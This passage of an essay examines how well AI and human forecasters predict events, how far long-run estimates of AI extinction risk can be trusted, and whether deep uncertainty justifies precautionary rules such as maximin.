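In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters and a team of the best bots answered the same 99 questions over the same period. The questions were about events due within months, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. The bot team scored −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, where zero means that the teams were equally accurate (Metaculus, 2026). A year earlier, the score was −20.03. On a yes-or-no question, a team scores about −20 if it gave the actual outcome a 41% chance when its opponents gave 50%, and about −1.25 if it gave 49.4%.

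The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The best bot alone scored −4.51. Teams of two to ten bots improved on that, scoring around −2, but teams of 30 or more did clearly worse because they included weak forecasters.

AI forecasters also rose in the rankings of the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and Preseen's AI came third. Metaculus users then gave only a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that bots came first, second and fifth. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

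Each cup has only about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, so luck strongly affects the rankings, as it does in Aldous's simulated tournaments. Three bots in the top five are also weaker evidence than three unrelated winners, because the bots may run on the same few language models and so tend to get lucky on the same questions.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes in *Not So Fast* (2026) that AI has caught up with them. It objects that the ForecastBench baseline dates from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Teamwork improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project's experiments, so a full superforecasting team would probably have set a higher baseline. People can now also use AI to help them forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 participants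 in which an assistant built on the older GPT-4 Turbo made people's forecasts 24–28% more accurate.

The company also criticises the choice of questions. One "market" question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster could largely answer from a climate database. Because ForecastBench tests several AI systems every two weeks, one might eventually beat the baseline by chance.

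Another objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives them the current price on market questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A system can get a good Brier score by repeating a good price, without any skill of its own. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 ForecastBench entrants and, after correcting for the number of tests, found none that had clearly beaten the price by August. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so by this standard the human forecasters hadn't proved their skill either.

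*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed preprint by a company called Vaticinus, reports that superforecasters' forecasts contained information that the market price lacked, while AI forecasts contained almost none. This is compatible with Dominus's result, because forecasts can add information without beating the price. However, the superforecasters' result comes from a single round of questions.

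Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on American interest rates, in which an AI system only matched the market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but one correct forecast is little evidence of skill.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would remove the problem of the old baseline. Even clear parity would only show that AI can match the best human forecasters, who have limits of their own. Astral Codex Ten quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitics, because most of the remaining error is irreducible. The results so far fit that prediction, but they would look the same if AI were passing human level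 and still improving.

AI that only matched superforecasters would still help people who can't afford to hire them. Hindustan Times puts the price of a human superforecast at more than $10,000 and the wait at a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An official who would otherwise rely on a hunch could get a much better forecast this way, at least on the kinds of question that researchers have tested.

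### Conditional, causal and long-range questions

Policymakers often need conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if they pass a law. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

A correct conditional forecast can still mislead. Suppose warning signs of an AI accident appear in half of all possible futures. Governments pass a safety law in 80% of the futures with warning signs and in 20% of the others. A serious accident follows in 20% of the futures with warning signs and 5% of the others, and the law makes no difference. The chance of an accident is then

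0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17% if the law passes, and
0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8% if it doesn't.

The law appears to double the danger only because governments pass it when danger is already high. To learn the law's effect, a forecaster has to compare futures that differ only in whether it passes. AI systems can work through many more combinations of circumstances than people can, but nobody can rerun history to check the answer. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

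Competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to build a track record on forecasts that span years. Researchers can test them on old questions, but a model that has been exposed to the outcome can't reliably set that information aside. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which models told to ignore the outcomes had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models with no information about them.

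Agreement between forecasters cannot replace a track record as evidence of accuracy. When Astral Codex Ten asked for the chance that colds in the United States would halve by 2040, FutureSearch's system gave 7%, Preseen's gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. All three may be right, but they could also agree because they relied on similar evidence and made the same mistake.

### Forecasts of scientific advances

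Success on ForecastBench may not carry over to science, where questions are often about things that have never happened. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on questions built from 4,760 advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. The models had to predict whether a given result would be achieved, by which method, and when.

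People and GPT-4o answered questions about 100 advances in AI research using the same evidence. People got 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions right and GPT-4o got 52.5%, where guessing would average 50%. On multiple-choice questions about methods, people scored 67% and GPT-4o 40%. GPT-4o is an old model, with training data that ends in October 2023, but newer models also scored close to 50% on yes-or-no questions across the full range of sciences. GPT-5.4 got 49.1% right and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 52.6%, both below the 57% that answering "no" every time would have scored. The study has no human results for the questions given to these newer models, so it doesn't show whether people would still beat them.

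The human lead may also be overstated. Many of the advances had already happened when people took the test, and some may have half-remembered an answer even though Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognised.

The newer models were much better at choosing the method. GPT-5.4 scored 79.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 69.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. So they could often recognise how a problem would be solved, but could not tell whether anyone would solve it in time. Letting them search earlier publications helped, but most of the gap in predicting dates remained. These were general-purpose models without the forecasting software that the leading ForecastBench entrants use.

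All six models dated the advances too late. The median error was six and a half months for GPT-5.4, 13 months for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 26 months for GPT-4o. Some of this error arises because the study includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. A forecaster who correctly thought that each result might come in any year from 2025 to 2030 would still appear to date them too late, because the study would count only the ones that came early.

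### Inherited errors

Language models learn from human writing, and developers also give them human advice about forecasting. Metaculus's standard instructions for its own bots are to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for most questions, and Tetlock's finding that simple rules beat experts supports it. But it would have been bad advice for forecasting results on mathematics benchmarks in 2021.

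AI forecasters seem to underestimate AI progress, as human forecasters have. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, shortly before OpenAI announced a proof of one, which is still unconfirmed. One unlikely event is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier misses on mathematics. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't fix the problem. Researchers at the institute said that when they tried this, the forecaster simply raised all its estimates about AI without working out what fast progress would imply.

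A known error is easier to remove. Developers can compare an AI system's past forecasts with the outcomes and adjust the new ones with a formula such as

log-odds of new forecast = a + b × log-odds of old forecast.

If the system's forecasts have been too close to 50%, b is above 1. With a = 0 and b = 1.3, a forecast of 80% becomes 86%. Metaculus found that an adjustment of this kind improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. But the adjustment requires many resolved questions and an error that stays the same over time. Forecasters who had corrected for the misses of 2021 and 2022 by raising every benchmark forecast would have worsened their 2025 forecast for SWE-bench Verified, which was already too high.

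Another worry is that many AI forecasters run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which have a stake in the answers when people ask how fast their products will improve and how dangerous they will be. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and an AI forecaster built on OpenAI's model isn't independent on questions about OpenAI.

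There is little evidence so far that companies have biased their models' answers towards hype. In Wu and colleagues' study, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek all predicted that advances would come later than they did, the opposite of the error hype would produce. A company might gain more from low estimates of danger, which the study didn't test. Asking rival companies' models the same questions could reveal a bias in one of them, but not a bias they all share.

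## How far can long-run estimates of AI risk be trusted?

People who argue for precaution often cite forecasts that AI may destroy humanity. These look much further ahead than most forecasts on which anyone has a track record. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes extinction. Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could mean something short of extinction. Axios adds that inside an AI laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while other people hear it as they would the chance of a plane crash.

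### Why 2100 is harder than next year

Steinhardt could correct his benchmark forecasts because he learned within a year how wrong they were. Nobody will get such feedback on a forecast of extinction by 2100, and even survival would be only weak evidence of who was right. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 0.38% chance and another gives it 3%. If humanity survives, the first will have given survival a 99.62% chance and the second 97%. Someone who had thought the two equally credible should then favour the first by only 50.7% to 49.3%.

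Forecasters of extinction also have no close precedent. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues distinguish dangers that have a statistical record, such as floods, which kill about one American in 8 million each year, from unique ones, such as a war with North Korea. Forecasters can sometimes estimate the risk of an unprecedented event from smaller events of the same kind. No human has seen an asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them. In 2022, Jean-Marc Salotti used the record of impacts on the Moon to estimate that the chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century is about 1 in 300 million. Forecasters of AI takeover have no comparable record of small takeovers to extrapolate from.

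### What the 2022 tournament found

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. For extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts.

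The AI experts disagreed with one another even more than with the superforecasters. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports that a quarter of the experts put the risk at 12% or more and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The middle half of the experts' estimates therefore spans a factor of 48, while the two groups' medians differ by a factor of eight. At least a quarter of the experts gave a lower estimate than the median superforecaster.

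Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They find this puzzling if people were methodically weighing evidence, but less so if people were looking for evidence to confirm their views on questions that would not be settled soon enough to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

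The format of the debate may also explain some of the disagreement. In the comments under the institute's announcement, one participant recalls being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and waiting so long for replies that they had forgotten their own reasoning. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A better-organised debate might have achieved more, but it probably wouldn't have produced agreement. Hickman (2024), a former employee of the institute, says in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that a follow-up study traced much of the disagreement to fundamental differences in worldview.

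Superforecasters and AI experts seem to disagree mostly about what happens after AGI arrives, rather than about when it will arrive. For example, some teams stressed how hard it would be to kill people in remote places, while others pointed to engineered pathogens. In a survey after the tournament, both groups estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. The median was 1% among 78 superforecasters and 6% among just over 20 AI experts. The same people's median tournament forecasts for extinction from AI, which did not assume AGI, were 0.225% and 2%. Assuming AGI therefore narrows the gap only from about ninefold to sixfold, although the definitions of extinction differed slightly and the expert sample is small.

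These answers also suggest that the superforecasters' misses on AI benchmarks do not fully explain why their risk estimate was lower than the experts'. Even if they had been certain in 2022 that AGI would arrive by 2070, their conditional estimate implies a risk of about 1%, still well below the experts' figure. Faster progress might have changed their conditional estimate too, but the survey did not test that.

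Nobody could score the forecasts for 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weak evidence that the risks are low, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. They may have done that well only because they belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

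### Are better forecasters less worried?

The Forecasting Research Institute found no sign that the most accurate forecasters on short-run questions agreed about long-run risks. It compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Agreement would have given us some reason to trust those forecasters' long-run estimates.

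With 38 questions, a real relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. Luck affects each person's score, which weakens any correlation with it:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill. Suppose it is 0.25, because nearly everyone did well on the many questions about rare events or slow changes. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on risk would then appear as 0.15. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the researchers would miss this one about half the time.

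Someone who is unusually good at forecasting AI may also get only an average overall score. The experts, for example, did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology, and these differences partly cancel in a score that combines the two subjects.

The result is still useful because it means neither side can dismiss the other as bad forecasters. But it doesn't show that the two sides are equally likely to be right. A strong correlation wouldn't have shown which side is right either, since people who forecast well over two years may not forecast well over 78. The next group of questions resolves in 2030, which will allow a test over eight years.

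### How the wording changes the answer

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When it asked for a percentage, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, close to the experts' 6%. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample examples such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

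Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. A request for a percentage suggests an answer between 1 and 99, while the examples made tiny chances seem normal. Because the institute changed the format and added examples at the same time, we can't tell which had more effect. Neither answer can count as the public's real opinion, and the apparent agreement between the graduates and the experts at 5–6% means very little. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousandth as large would still change an estimate by a factor of 750.

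AI researchers are sensitive to wording too. In the 2023 survey, their dates were 2047 for every task but 2116 for every occupation, even though occupations consist of tasks. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found another wording effect in the same data. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the probability reached a stated level, and the other half gave the probability for a stated number of years. The table shows the median answers.

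| Question | Years until an even chance | Chance within a stated time |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 20 | 30% in 20 years, 50% in 40 years |
| Machines can do every occupation | 70 | 2% in 20 years, 10% in 50 years |

Experts' answers to the same question about tasks put a 50% chance at 2043 or 2063, depending on whether they were asked for a year or a probability. Adamczewski pooled all four versions of the question and got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He recommends reporting a range like this instead of a single year, and showing how much the experts disagree. A quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

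Sandkühler and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers in the same survey, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The wording affected their answers much less than it affected the college graduates' answers, and many of the researchers saw a substantial risk under each wording.

Estimates also depend on who answers and what they are told to assume. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. After the event, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. These people had chosen to attend and had just heard the book's argument. They were also asked to assume that AI development would continue unimpeded, whereas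 the tournament's participants had to allow for the possibility that people would intervene.

The result can also depend on how the estimates are averaged. In Adamczewski's example, two experts put a risk at 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary average is 5.05%, but the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to very small numbers, is 1.0%. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that ordinary averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and he calculates a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. The ordinary average is correct if each expert has an even chance of being exactly right, but the geometric mean may be closer if both are making noisy guesses at the same number.

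### The dispute over the expert panel

Question wording also led the Forecasting Research Institute to make a mistake in 2025. It reported 23% as its expert panel's probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid) as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030.

titotal explained why the answer isn't a probability of rapid progress. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She thinks that 90% of the panel would recognise it if it happened, and that 20% would choose "rapid" even if it didn't. Under the panel's scoring rule, her best answer is the average she expects:

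0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20% = 27%.

Anyone who read that answer as a probability would think she was almost three times as confident in rapid progress as she is. Probably few respondents did this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some of the answers may therefore be probabilities, and there is no way to tell which ones.

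Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) that the slow scenario was much too fast for the lowest option, and worried that it would bias answers upwards. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" also covered slower progress, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. A few months later, METR measured a time horizon of 12 hours, which suggests that the programming part was not unrealistic, although METR's tasks are not freelance jobs. The household robots support Bouchard's objection better.

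By December 2025 the institute had corrected the report. It defended the design, arguing that researchers can score forecasts of the panel's future votes, whereas people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid. It also pointed out that its main findings did not depend on this question, which was one of 18, and titotal agreed that the rest of the report stands. He suggested asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions that can be scored.

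### The case against using these numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, they say, and a number alone is not enough. They consider three ways to justify such an estimate, and in their view none works. Forecasters can extrapolate from similar events, as car insurers do, but nothing resembles extinction by AI closely enough. Forecasters can calculate the risk from a trusted theory, as astronomers partly do with asteroids, but no such theory of AI exists. Forecasters can also point to a good record on other questions, but skill at predicting elections may not carry over, and ordinary scoring hardly penalises exaggerated estimates of rare risks.

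They support the point about scoring with a thought experiment in which one forecaster always gives the true probability and another does the same but never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, they calculate, the Brier score would need on the order of a trillion questions to show reliably that the first forecaster is better. They conclude that nobody could ever detect the second forecaster's exaggeration.

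That conclusion is too strong, because they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the outcomes swamps the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels. With a floor of ε, the second forecaster's score is worse by an average of ε³/3 per question, and the variance of the difference is about ε⁴/3. For 95% confidence, the number of questions needed is about

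1.645² × (ε⁴/3) / (ε³/3)² ≈ 8/ε².

With a floor of 1%, researchers would need about 80,000 questions, or about 800 if they ask only about events with a chance below 1%. A tournament of that size would be difficult but possible. It would show who exaggerates rare risks in general, but not whether the same people exaggerate AI risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI is immensely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Election results would expose a biased group of forecasters within a few years, but no results will correct a bias about extinction. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find them less persuasive and set them aside on the grounds that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden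 of proof. That principle determines who must justify a restriction, and it gives no reason to think the true risk is low.

They still favour government policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful. But they reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that a restriction would raise it.

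### Do decisions need probabilities anyway?

The main reply is that officials can't avoid judging how likely a danger is, so they may as well do it openly. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that decision-makers rely on forecasts implicitly whenever they think about complex topics. A government that spends nothing on preventing an AI catastrophe acts as if the risk were very small or prevention were useless.

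Hickman adds that words are a poor substitute for numbers. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers what various phrases for likelihood meant, their answers differed widely. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people interpret numbers differently too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%.

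Others can check numerical estimates for consistency. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after a major cyberattack carried out with AI. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures contradict each other, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the overall estimate. The contradiction supports her argument, since nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely". However, consistent estimates can still be wrong, so her argument doesn't show that anyone's estimate is accurate.

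Another reply is that a policy may not require an accurate estimate. In a comment quoted in Gary Marcus's newsletter, a doctoral researcher who models AI risk says that the probability of catastrophe matters only in relation to specific decisions, so the first step is to find the threshold at which a decision would change. In a simple cost–benefit calculation, a policy is worthwhile if the risk exceeds

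break-even risk = cost / (share of the risk removed × harm).

Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of harm, roughly a year of the world's output. The costs and effects in the table are invented.

| Policy | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests for new AI systems | $5 billion | 10% | 0.05% |
| A long pause in AI development | $5 trillion | 50% | 10% |

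The tests are worthwhile and the pause is not at both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, so the two groups could agree on both policies though their estimates differ eightfold. The tests are also worthwhile across the middle half of the experts' estimates, from 0.25% to 12%, but the pause becomes worthwhile near the top of that range. Someone who believed the risk was 1 in 30 million would reject both. People can therefore settle some policy questions with a wide range of estimates, as long as they roughly agree on the limits of that range.

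They would also have to agree on the other numbers. If the harm includes all the people who would never be born, it might be a thousand times greater, and the pause would then be worthwhile at a risk of 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such reasoning can justify almost any measure on almost no evidence. The share of the risk that a policy removes may be even harder to estimate than the risk itself, because most estimates already include some guess about how people will respond. A forecaster might give a low number only because she expects governments to act, so her forecast would not be a reason for them to do nothing. And if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development makes extinction more likely, the pause would increase the risk, and no estimate of that risk, however high, would justify it.

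## Does deep uncertainty justify precaution?

A break-even calculation helps only if officials can tell which side of the threshold the risk is on. Some people argue that if officials have no grounds for assigning any probability, they should guard against the worst possible outcome. This last step of the argument from cognitive limits assumes that officials cannot estimate the probabilities, and that caution is the right response when they can't.

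### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require protective action before anyone has shown that a serious harm is likely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. At the 1998 Wingspread conference, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists went further, saying that people should take precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof.

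The Rio version is weak because it only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, though officials do use that excuse. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental reviews of nuclear facilities because nobody could quantify the risk. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026). A supporter of cost-benefit analysis could accept the Rio version without changing their method. In *The precautionary principle*, the philosopher Katie Steele similarly treats the principle as advice on how to set up a decision, for example by listing every possible outcome, including the uncertain ones.

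The Wingspread version requires action, so it needs a stronger defence. Taken literally, it can also contradict itself. It could require a government to ban an AI system that designs drugs because the system could help someone make a weapon, but also forbid the ban because it might leave the world without a treatment in the next pandemic. The philosopher Daniel Steel therefore proposes a consistency test, under which a version of the principle is usable only if it doesn't also advise against the precaution it recommends.

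Shifting the burden of proof to developers is less extreme than it sounds, because they would have to show that a product is safe to some agreed standard, not with certainty. It also gives them a reason to look for problems, whereas a developer may prefer not to know about them if the law treats its product as safe until someone proves otherwise.

Versions of the precautionary principle differ so much that an appeal to it means little until the speaker says which one. Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who defends the principle, conceded in *A core precautionary principle* (2006) that it had no commonly accepted definition. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to him, denies that anyone can even rank precautionary practices from weak to strong.

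### Does every event have a probability?

The economists Knight and Keynes held that some events have no probability that anyone could justify. The social theorist Jon Elster later gave the example of whether Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. A political scientist could give a probability if pressed, but nobody would consider acting on it.

Keynes observed that people still have to make decisions, so they assume the future will resemble the present, trust current prices and go along with the majority. He thought these habits flimsy, but they closely resemble the no-change rules, prediction markets and averages that often beat individual forecasters in the studies described earlier. Most of those studies covered months or a few years, whereas Keynes was thinking of decades, so he may have been right about longer forecasts.

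The statistician Leonard Savage developed the main alternative to Knight's view in 1954. In his theory, people's choices reveal their probabilities. Suppose Anna is indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if AI can do every human job by 2050 and a ticket with a 30% chance of paying $100. Her probability for the event is then 30%, even if she has never thought of a number. The economist Milton Friedman followed Savage and rejected Knight's distinction.

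People don't always choose as Savage's theory requires. Many would rather bet on an urn that holds equal numbers of blue and green balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins the prize. No probabilities fit these choices, because both colours in the second urn would have to be less likely than 50%. Savage's followers can answer that such people are irrational. A more serious problem is that a choice can reveal a probability without giving any reason to believe it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers.

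Savage's theory also applies more narrowly than Friedman's use of it suggests. Savage described its domain as a "small world", in which the decision-maker has a list of every state that might turn out to be true (Dominitz and Manski, 2026, *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*), but nobody has such a list for AI in 2060.

Friedman is right that an official who acts, or decides not to, is in effect assuming some probability, though there may be no evidence for it, as Knight argued. For many questions about AI, the evidence supports a range of probabilities but not a single figure, which Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty.

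### Choosing without probabilities

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each outcome with what the decision-maker could have had:

regret = best payoff available in that situation − payoff received.

The decision-maker then chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Neither rule uses probabilities. As an example with invented payoffs, suppose a government must decide whether to let companies deploy a powerful new AI system freely or make them delay it.

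| Option | Payoff if the system is safe | Payoff if it is dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy freely | +100 | −1,000 | 950 |
| Delay | +60 | −50 | 40 |

The government delays under maximin because the worst outcome of delay is −50, compared with −1,000 for free deployment. It also delays under minimax regret, because delaying a safe system forgoes 40 points, while freely deploying a dangerous one loses 950 points more than delay would have.

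Someone who has a probability p that the system is dangerous can compare expected payoffs instead:

deploy: 100 − 1,100p
delay: 60 − 110p.

Delay is better when 990p is more than 40, that is, when p is above about 4%. If p is 1%, a government that followed either of the other rules would give up about 30 points on average for safety.

Maximin and minimax regret can also disagree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, make no difference or fail, and would harm animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst result is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so under maximin one leaves the lake alone. But the maximum regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without it, so under minimax regret one treats the lake.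 Hansson considers inaction the precautionary choice, while the economists Chisholm and Clarke defend minimax regret as the better version of precaution. Since both choices protect something, appealing to precaution doesn't settle which one to make.

### When maximin is reasonable

Maximin is a poor general rule. Anyone who followed it everywhere would give up large gains to avoid slightly worse losses. John Rawls, who used it in his theory of justice, thought it suited only special circumstances. He gave three conditions:

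1. Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, or the probabilities are extremely uncertain.
2. The person choosing cares little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that one could hardly accept.

Gardiner built his version of the precautionary principle on these conditions. In his example, option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If they had no idea of the odds, most people would choose B, because the extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot. He added that the threat must be realistic, since otherwise any fantasy could justify a precaution. He thought climate change met all the conditions, partly because the world economy could manage the cost of cutting emissions.

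AI meets the third condition if extinction is a realistic outcome. Whether it meets the first depends on the question, because forecasts a year ahead have a track record and forecasts for 2100 do not. The second is the hardest to meet. Delay gives up 40 of a possible 100 points in the table, which someone with a disease that AI might help cure would not consider a small loss.

Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic also depends on probability, because calling a threat realistic means judging that its chance is not negligible. A person with no probabilities at all couldn't make that judgement. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) identifies the same difficulty in proposals to protect AI systems that might be able to suffer. Protection would begin above some probability of sentience, but nobody can say with confidence whether a given system exceeds that threshold.

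### Four objections to maximin

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin when probabilities are unknown. One is that the rule is trivial under Rawls's conditions, because nobody needs a theory to recommend avoiding disaster when doing so means giving up almost nothing. Sunstein accepts that real disputes are about precautions that require large sacrifices. He warns that eliminating the worst cases for AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A defender of maximin therefore has to show that it is still reasonable when Rawls's second condition, that little of value is given up, fails.

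Many economists object that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Such a person would refuse a 99.9999% chance of great wealth because of a 0.0001% chance of something terrible. Sunstein answers that this example assumes known probabilities, while maximin is meant for cases where nobody knows them. His answer works only if regulators know nothing about the probabilities. If they know that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, following maximin does look extreme.

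Friedman's claim that unknown probabilities don't exist is another objection. Sunstein rejects it for the reason his Labradors illustrate.

Sunstein considers the last objection, that complete ignorance is rare, the strongest. Regulators can usually give at least a range for the probability. In the table, a range wholly above 4% favours delay, and one wholly below it favours deployment. A special rule is needed only if the range includes 4%, as the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk in the 2022 tournament does. Sunstein grants that complete ignorance is unusual but thinks we are living with some cases of it. He asks how anyone could decide whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm within 50 years is 10% or 60%.

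His own approach is to weigh how much worse one option's worst case is against what is lost by choosing the other. If one option yields either 10 or −5, and another yields either 15 or −6, maximin favours the first, but that would be a mistake if the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters. He also imagines a society that faces hundreds of possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities. If it spends money to eliminate every one, it may have none left to address harms that are very bad but not catastrophic, even if they are 90% likely.

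Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and avoiding it doesn't mean giving up very large gains. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when the chance of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI as an example. He accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions. This is hard to reconcile with his warning about the extraordinary gains AI could bring, since too much precaution might forfeit much of those gains.

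### When delay is dangerous too

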